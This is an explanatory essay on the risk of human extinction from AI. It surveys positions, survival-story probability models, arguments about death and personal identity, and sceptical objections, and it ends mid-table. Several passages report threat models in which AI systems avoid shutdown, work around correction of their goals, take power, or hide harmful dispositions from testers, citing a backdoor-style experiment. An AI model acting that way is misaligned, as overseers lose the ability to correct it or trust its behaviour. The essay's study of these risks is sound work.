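# Should we worry about extinction by AI? The main positions, and the arguments from death and personal identity

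## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would mean that AI systems much more capable than people caused the death of everyone on Earth. Most discussion of it concerns superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at achieving goals in almost every domain. If such a system pursued goals that conflicted with human survival, people would have little chance of stopping it. Several leading AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies have called reducing this danger a global priority. Others dismiss the danger, for reasons ranging from doubts about the engineering to old arguments about death and the self.

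Forecasts explain only part of this disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that AI kills everyone this century at one in ten. Ana calls it the most important problem in the world, while Ben says it hardly matters. Neither has miscalculated, and no experiment on an AI system would settle their disagreement, because both could revise their estimate by the same amount and still disagree. Ben could have either of two reasons, and each needs its own reply. He may think that everybody dies eventually and that after extinction nobody would be left to regret anything. Or he may think that AI offers people now alive so much that a one-in-ten risk is worth taking.

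### Four questions

A verdict like Ana's or Ben's depends on how likely extinction by AI is, how bad it would be and for whom, and who may take the risk.

People who say "it won't happen" are answering the question of likelihood and can agree with Ana about everything else. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, gives reasons for not being very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a 2023 article on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), grants that readers should care about extinction, since they and their families would die terribly, but objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI system could kill everyone. People who dismiss the risk this way sometimes overlook dangers that don't depend on an AI system escaping control. Nielsen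 (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find such an escape implausible and then wrongly drop the whole worry, when the deeper danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies.

"It wouldn't be so bad" is a claim about value, and someone who holds it could think extinction has any probability, even certainty. Someone who says "It is worth the risk" can admit that extinction is possible and would be dreadful, and still judge that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger. That judgement raises the questions of whose benefits count and who gets to decide, since a bet can be good for everyone even if nobody has the right to place it on everyone's behalf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reports critics who ask whether it would not be wildly irresponsible to expose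 the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation, and he names Hunt and Yampolskiy among the writers who liken AI development to Russian roulette.

People often multiply likelihood by badness. A one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths comes to eight million expected deaths. Counting future generations makes the figure enormously larger, even though no one has learned anything new about AI. Truthdig objects that the same method would give you a reason never to sneeze again if someone warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe. The objection has some force against tiny, made-up probabilities, but much less against Ana and Ben's one in ten.

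### Extinction, existential catastrophe, disempowerment

Extinction means that the last member of the species *Homo sapiens* dies and no more follow. An AI system would cause extinction if, for example, it released a pathogen that killed everybody, including people in the Amazon and Antarctica.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The term comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes his definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell would qualify, although billions of people would live under it. The definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, not to our species in particular, so it is unclear whether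 the end of *Homo sapiens* would always count if AI systems could be "human" in some wider sense.

Other writers define existential catastrophe differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli compares several definitions. Hilary Greaves's is the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, while Cappelen and colleagues speak of humanity not surviving, but count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as cases of it. Because such definitions cover more than extinction, the probability of existential catastrophe will usually be higher than the probability of extinction. A person who says they don't care about "existential risk" may also care a great deal about everyone dying. Truthdig's article takes this position. It rejects the wide concept because the "potential" in question involves colonised galaxies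 and trillions of digital people, which it finds no reason to want.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of people who remain numerous and materially prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Elections and parliaments might well persist but no longer change anything. The paper counts a case as disempowerment only if people lose both this influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A hospital that hands diagnosis over to software therefore does not disempower anyone in this sense, as long as people could take the job back.

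This could happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that because the large systems people live in have always relied on humans, humans have had some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Advances in AI could gradually remove that reliance. The paper considers it an existential catastrophe if people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious and treats the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, which a reader might doubt. Someone optimistic about the future the AI systems would create will think much less has been lost.

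Disempowerment also limits how far Ben's argument from death applies. That "we all die anyway" may bear on whether a sudden end is so terrible, but it doesn't yet address the prospect of grandchildren who live full lives under arrangements they can never change.

### Worse for someone, or simply worse

Suppose that everyone now alive will live to eighty in good health, and that each of their lives will go exactly as well whether or not they have children. In one outcome they have no children, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. In the other they have children, and thousands of happy generations follow.

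On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The quiet ending is then no worse than the alternative, because the people alive do equally well in both and the children who are never born do not exist to miss out. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse because it contains less good, even if it is worse for no one, so the quiet ending is worse, probably far worse. Philosophers have taken both sides. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, while Jan Narveson, in 1967, saw nothing bad in it so long as people chose it freely.

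If AI instead killed everyone next year, both views would condemn the outcome but disagree about which losses to count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the person-affecting loss for the population at the time. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, or about 240 billion years of life. He placed that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that someone who counts only these losses should see existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern". So a person-affecting view does not by itself lead to Ben's indifference.

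The phrase "will exist anyway" covers fewer people than it seems to. Almost any policy with large effects changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who gets born. Bostrom observes that competing actions would typically lead to separate sets of future people, none of whom is better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the AI debate, the person-affecting view therefore applies only to people alive today and existing fetuses.

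### The same person, or one exactly like them

Asking for whom extinction would be bad also means asking what it takes for someone to go on existing. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing over time, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two new copies of a paperback may be exactly alike, but they are two books. If you spill coffee on your copy, it changes but is still the book you bought. Similarly, a seven-year-old and the seventy-year-old she becomes are very different but are one person. If a machine scanned you and built a duplicate with all your memories, the duplicate would be exactly like you, but it would be hard to claim that the two of you, standing side by side, were one person.

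Cases are harder when the original is gone. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions the more radical possibility of uploading minds to computers and making periodic backup copies. If someone starts up the backup after the body has died, either the dead person has survived or a new person just like them has come into being. Which of these has happened depends on what a person is. Sauchelli sets out two main theories. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, and a computer file is not that organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self that persists through mental continuity, so a backup might be the same person. Supporters of this approach disagree about what has to connect earlier mental states to later ones. A causal chain might be enough, or the states might have to occur in the same brain.

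The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's continued existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections of this sort. This view is called reductionism about personal identity, and some people take it to show that death, and therefore extinction, destroys less than we suppose.

### How the debate arose

Bostrom's 2003 paper gave the most ambitious version of the worry. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that about 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans could live around each, which makes room for 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while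 our choices shift the date of settlement by years or decades. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The argument depends on an impersonal view. Bostrom noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people now alive would need advanced medicine soon to see any of the benefits.

Bostrom wrote about the subject again in 2013, in a policy journal, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His influence is clear from his critics. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight to his *Astronomical Waste*. The essay judges AI with the same tools we use for housing policy, medicine or war.

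The question reached the wider public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. The statement doesn't give a probability or explain why extinction would be bad, which presumably helped so many different people to sign it.

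Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute left much less room for doubt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that life on Earth will end if AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. They want a global ban. The publisher wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI *will* kill us all. Soares said on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* that he and Yudkowsky fought for "would" because the title begins with "if" and people can still change course.

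In 2026 Bostrom responded to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and he weighed the gamble of building it for people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom called this position accelerationism and said it was abhorrent in present circumstances.

### The positions

| Position | What it claims | Which question it answers | Who holds it |
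|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | Superhuman AI would kill everyone, so states should forbid its development | How likely | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| It won't happen | AI systems will probably not kill everyone, or nobody has shown how they could | How likely | Smith; the author of Truthdig's article |
| The long future comes first | Extinction would forfeit vast numbers of good lives, so reducing the risk outranks almost everything | How bad | Bostrom in 2003, on behalf of utilitarians who count all possible lives |
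| Equivalence view | Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves | How bad, for whom | Narveson |
| We all die anyway | Extinction only brings forward deaths that were coming | How bad, for whom | A rejoinder more than a school; Bostrom in 2026 starts from the same fact |
| No self lasts | Death destroys no enduring self, so extinction takes less than we fear | For whom | People who extend Parfit's reductionism; Parfit himself thought extinction enormously bad |
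| AI could be us | If some AI systems count as "us", the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be our end | For whom | Sauchelli explores it; Toby Ord would include new kinds of moral agents in "humanity" |
| Successionism | Replacement of humanity by suitable AI would be acceptable or good | How bad | The computer scientist Richard Sutton |
| Pro-extinctionism | A world without humans would be better, however wrong the killing | How bad | The philosopher David Benatar, who accepts only voluntary extinction |
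| A good gamble | For people now alive, the chance of far longer lives can justify even a high risk | For whom, given how likely | Bostrom in 2026, who leaves the impersonal perspective for later work |
| Not yours to gamble | Nobody may expose the whole species to such a risk | Who may take the risk | Critics who liken AI development to Russian roulette |

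## Whether AI could kill everyone: the argument and the doubts

Ana and Ben agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but most people who argue about the danger can't agree on a number. Some researchers put the chance above nine in ten unless governments intervene, while some sceptics say nobody can meaningfully give it a probability.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for worry to two premises:

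1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both are true, humanity will not survive, so anyone who expects us to survive must expect at least one to be false. The three philosophers ask how either could be false and call each answer a survival story. This puts some of the burden of proof on optimists, since survival stories, like stories of destruction, may be speculative.

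Cappelen and his co-authors count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. They consider the next few thousand years, not just this century. A reader who cares only about extinction, or only about people now alive, should expect a lower risk than they estimate.

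### Four ways to survive

The science might be too hard for anyone ever to build an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity, a scenario the paper calls technical plateau. One reason to believe this is that "superintelligence" may not be a coherent idea. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language, creativity and much else, and these may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Other doubters say that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for a few decades but hardly for millennia. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough to threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

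Humanity might instead ban the research, an outcome the paper calls cultural plateau. The ban would have to hold for thousands of years, although each company and country would profit from breaking it and everyone else would share the risk. An accident could motivate a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but deaths don't always have that effect. Cars kill over a million people a year and we keep driving them. If an accident could lead to a ban, preventing one could make extinction more likely. Suppose engineers stop an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and years later one of those gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates prepare to use accidents to build support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents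 happen.

The remaining stories accept that extremely powerful systems will exist. In the alignment story, destroying humanity would not serve these systems' goals. This could be true even of systems that aren't kind, such as one occupied entirely with obscure mathematics or one that left Earth to explore space. But AI companies have no use for a system that leaves, so they would build another that stayed. They want AI workers that promote a company's interests over long periods, often at the expense of other people. Such workers would also need energy and materials that humans need.

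In the oversight story, some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. One objection is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. Suppose the chance of a fatal lapse is one in a thousand each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one lapse in a thousand years is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Over fifty years it is only about 5%, so the objection depends heavily on the long time span.

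The annual risk might also fall as AI systems help improve the safeguards. If it began at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed one in five hundred. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly. They expect new abilities to outpace the safeguards occasionally, and developers who have made one system safe to start on a more powerful one.

### Multiplying the chances

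Any one of these stories would save us, so doom requires all four to fail. Write *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* for the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

Someone who gives every story an even chance gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people:

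| Chance that the story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of doom** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** | **65.61%** |

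The strong optimist rates each story nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and ends up with a chance of doom 6,561 times smaller. If the moderate optimist changes only one estimate and becomes 90% confident in alignment, the chance of doom drops from 6.25% to 1.25%. If that confidence instead falls to 10%, the chance of doom rises to 11.25%.

It is also easy to enter the wrong numbers. You might judge each safeguard on its own, give it even odds, and enter 0.5 four times. But the commercial race that defeats a ban could also lead companies to skimp on alignment and oversight. Suppose that, once both plateaus have failed, alignment and oversight each fail half the time but always fail together. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, double the original 6.25%.

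Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's column because they think every story faces serious difficulties. They are right that a low total requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the plateaus a combined chance of 50% and wants to keep the chance of doom below 5% must be more than 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work. But Cappelen and colleagues leave some ways to survive out of the model, such as luck or a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, though they mention these and invite readers to add them. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the bottom row.

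I don't put much weight on any of the totals. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree. If one says 2% and the other 50%, they can go through the stories and might find that they differ only about alignment.

### Why a powerful system might be dangerous

The second premise sounds odd at first, because hardly anyone wants to build a machine that kills people. Its supporters usually rely on two ideas about goals. An AI system has a "goal" here if it keeps acting in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

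The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any ultimate goal. A chess program doesn't become kinder as it gets better at chess. If the thesis is correct, a system could understand that people object to killing and still disregard their objection. People often assume instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand right and wrong and behave accordingly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values.

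According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different ultimate goals make the same intermediate steps useful. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for fuel. An AI system that designs bridges could design more with more computers, and none after someone switched it off. So it would have a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, even though its goal involves no hostility to people.

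These ideas alone don't show that AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the other steps. People would have to build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to get their way. The systems would then control most of the future. As a counterargument, AI Impacts suggests it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals.

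*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes this objection. The claim that a superintelligent system *could* have terrible goals is easy to defend, and it is enough to justify caution. It is much harder to defend the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection, so that alignment is extremely unlikely. The essay argues that people defend the first claim and then assume the second, which makes hostile AI look more probable than it is. I think this is a fair criticism, because we learn very little about how often developers will produce a goal from the fact that it is possible.

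Cappelen and colleagues agree that AI systems don't get their goals at random, but they don't find this reassuring. Companies train AI systems to compete on their behalf and then try to keep them under control, and both practices could create conflict. So we need to know what training does to a system's goals, and nobody can work that out from the orthogonality thesis alone.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

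Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to the bold claim, and they try to derive it from how developers build AI systems. They predict that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. They don't say that safe superintelligence is impossible. *The Problem*, an essay from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the reasoning in more detail.

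MIRI begins by arguing that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add processors to a machine far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull.

Such a system would also be very likely to pursue goals, because long and difficult tasks require it. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program. If you block its plan, it finds another, and it keeps playing to win whatever you do. A system that could run a large engineering project would need the same persistence in a much messier world. But persistence towards the wrong goal is dangerous, and the system would work around attempts to correct that goal, as Stockfish works around a blocked plan.

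MIRI then argues that developers can't reliably give an AI system the right goal. Developers train a modern system rather than writing it line by line. The training process adjusts an enormous network until its behaviour scores well, but the engineers have only a limited idea of what goes on inside. Natural selection illustrates what could go wrong. It "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans ended up loving sugar and fat. Those tastes helped our ancestors eat well, but they stopped leading to good nutrition once we could make junk food. Similarly, training could give an AI system goals that fit its developers' wishes during training but differ from them later.

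Engineers normally fix this sort of problem by trial and error. MIRI thinks they can't do that here and would have to succeed on the first critical try, because some problems will appear only when a system is already powerful enough to prevent its own correction.

In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the danger comes from indifference, not malice. A superintelligence might pursue millions of strange ends, and keeping today's humans alive, happy and free would not be the best way to achieve any of them. It would have uses for the resources we depend on, and a reason to act against us early, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This pessimism is not new. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*,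 recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for MIRI on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

The best reply I know of accepts much of this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that current AI systems may run on a tangle of alien drives. But if their fairly good behaviour already comes from such a tangle, more powerful systems could behave as well or better for similar reasons. Image classifiers process pictures in a somewhat inhuman way, and carefully altered images that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they may still be reliable enough to use. So alien drives don't by themselves imply catastrophic behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show why greater power would make such drives lead to catastrophe.

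MIRI replies that today's systems can't take over the world, so their good conduct doesn't tell us what they would do if they could. Similarly, you learn little about whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model trained with secret instructions could keep them hidden during evaluation. The experiment shows that a model can hide a harmful disposition from its testers, but since the researchers planted the instructions themselves, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

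The image classifiers also support both sides. It is reassuring that they usually fail on strange images only when somebody looks for such images, but a system powerful enough to reshape the world could create unfamiliar situations itself. However, developers can test and retrain an AI system at every stage, which nobody did with humans as we evolved. I think the reply is strong enough to undermine a figure of 90%, because that figure is reasonable only if present success at alignment is almost no evidence of later success. The reply doesn't show that the risk is small, because we don't know how well good behaviour carries over from weak systems to very powerful ones, and we have no very powerful ones to test.

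### Distraction, frailty and checkpoints

Many sceptics don't engage with any of this, and their objections appear mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of these objections as formal arguments and find all three inadequate.

The best known says that talk of extinction is a distraction. According to this argument, such talk has several bad effects:

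- It feeds hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they lobby to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies steer public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

Meanwhile people neglect the harm AI does now, through misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have both made versions of this case.

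Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that worry about extinction causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably explains the growth in worry too. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

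Their evidence shows that people have kept caring about present harms, but not how much more they would have cared if no one had mentioned extinction. A bigger problem for the distraction argument is that it only concerns the effects of talking about extinction. The chance that AI would kill us might be the same even if everyone stopped talking about it.

A related objection, which does bear on priorities, is that other catastrophic threats are more credible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of claims, finds five speakers who say this. Their examples are climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict. But AI-enabled conflict already involves AI, and AI could make engineered pathogens worse, so worrying about these threats partly means worrying about AI.

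The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens our existence only in combination with human carelessness, greed, malice or bad judgement. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would reduce the risk from AI. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues reply with a dilemma. If "frailty" means specific failings such as recklessness, some disasters might not involve it, since several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If "frailty" covers every decision that leads to a disaster, the argument is true but trivial, because any harm from technology involves some human decision. To find out which decisions matter, we would have to study the very scenarios that, on this argument, we should neglect.

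Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, lend some support to the frailty argument. They wrote partly to answer people who, like Truthdig, ask "But how?" They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. In three of these five cases, people or human organisations want others dead and use AI to kill them, so even someone who thinks machines will never have goals of their own has reason to worry. But survival requires preventing all five, and better human behaviour may not be enough to stop an AI system that intends to kill.

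Some people hold a broader version of this outlook and regard AI as a normal technology. They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while regulators, courts and engineers learn to manage it. A system that performs brilliantly in a laboratory has no power over a hospital or an army until people choose to give it some, and they can take their time deciding. This view challenges both premises of the original argument by suggesting that intelligence isn't the same as power and that people will have time to correct mistakes.

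Swoboda and colleagues give a reason for doubt. If superintelligent AI does threaten our existence, we probably get only one chance to respond correctly. We learned from disasters with cars and power stations because most people survived them. The disagreement seems to me to depend on whether an AI system could gain power that nobody had decided to give it. If it couldn't, slow adoption would protect us.

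The checkpoints argument is a more definite version of the same hope. Before a superintelligence could kill us, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. Each step is a chance to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of deliberate misuse.

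Swoboda and colleagues doubt any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. By definition it would be far better than us at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in computer systems, so it could act without our permission. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and new abilities have often surprised them. Developers would also have to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

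This is convincing about a full superintelligence, partly because the definition guarantees it, but less convincing about the systems that would come before. A system that was better than us at programming but poor at persuasion might try something harmful, fail, and give everyone a warning. Whether we get such warnings depends on how quickly AI systems pass through the stage at which they are dangerous but beatable. Pinker and Schmidt assumed there would be plenty of time, while Yudkowsky and Soares think we can't count on any.

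### What the estimates measure

People in the field call their estimates P(doom), where "doom" usually includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Each person combines their own guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

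Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that we can't assign a valid probability to AI doom, because that would require past occurrences and a known mechanism, and AI doom has neither. If they are right, neither the pessimists' "10%" nor the optimists' "practically zero" has any basis, and we still have to decide what to build.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Most gave a lower figure. The question asked them to assume that AI would outperform humans at every task. A respondent who gave 10% on that assumption, but thought such AI had only an even chance of arriving, would put the overall risk from it at 5%. Extinction was also only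 one example of an extremely bad outcome, so someone who feared a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer.

Well-known individuals have also given estimates, which the same paper and MIRI's essay collect:

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None stated |
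| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None stated |
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes, time periods and conditions. One of Hinton's two figures is for extinction within twenty years, while the other has no deadline and a vaguer outcome, so they don't contradict each other. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments doing little, so someone who expected a strong response could accept it and still give a much lower overall estimate. Only Hinton's 10% and MIRI's 90% clearly refer to everyone dying.

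The estimates are weak evidence for any particular number. Knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at predicting what states and companies will do with it, and people who choose to speak publicly about doom may not be typical of their field. The survey is less open to this second problem because it reached researchers who weren't known for worrying about AI. More than a third of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so it's hard to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of people who don't understand the technology.

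## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

Two people who agree on the probability of extinction by AI can still disagree about how much would be lost besides the lives of the people it killed. Most discussion of this starts from a comparison that Derek Parfit made in 1984 between three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

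Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these from best to worst in that order, but Parfit asked which difference is larger. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was much larger.

If you count only people now alive, Parfit seems to be wrong. A war that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. But those 80 million could have children and rebuild. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far, and killing the last 1% would prevent the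 rest.

### Counting the people who would never live

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan put a number on this loss. He supposed that humanity could survive another 10 million years, with a stable population and an average lifespan of 100 years. If about five billion people are alive at a time, each century brings five billion new people, and 10 million years contain 100,000 centuries:

5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or 500 trillion people.

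Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. One millionth of 500 trillion is 500 million, so the measure saves 500 million lives in expectation. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 8,000. Including future people makes the measure 62,500 times as valuable.

This calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise last 10 million years and that most of those lives would be worth living. It also gives a life the same weight whenever it occurs. If you discounted future lives by just 1% a year, a person living a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a person today. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because someone's pain doesn't seem to matter less when they are born later. The calculation also assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which people with person-affecting views deny.

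Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the stars in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that each second of delay in settling them loses ten trillion potential lives if humans remain biological, or about 10<sup>29</sup> if people could live as minds on computers. He concluded that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought many non-utilitarians should agree, including those who value friendship, character or art as well as pleasure, provided they don't discount the future or care less about each person because many others are doing well.

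Arguments like these led to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important things we can do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version of it. They estimate that the future will contain about 10<sup>24</sup> lives in expectation, and that every $100 spent on preventing engineered or natural plagues saves 200 million lives in expectation, as reported in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023). In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord added urgency by estimating the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

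### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates two things that could be bad about the end of humanity. Going extinct is the process of dying out, and being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no people. Similarly, you can dread a painful death without dreading being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Torres groups the main positions into three families by what they add to this claim.

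On an equivalence view, extinction is a disaster with the highest possible death toll, and it is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad too, because of what is lost when no one comes after. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on, although most of them would condemn killing people to bring it about.

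Imagine a disaster that kills more and more people over a week. All three camps, apart from a few extremists, think that each death makes things worse. Once the last person dies, things stop getting worse according to the equivalence theorist, suddenly get much worse according to the further-loss theorist, and start to improve according to the pro-extinctionist.

Extinction by AI could happen in different ways. An AI system might attack us with drones and pathogens. It might kill everyone instantly, without warning or pain. Or it might persuade everyone, with honest arguments, that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over the next 120 years.

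| How it happens | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionism |
|---|---|---|---|
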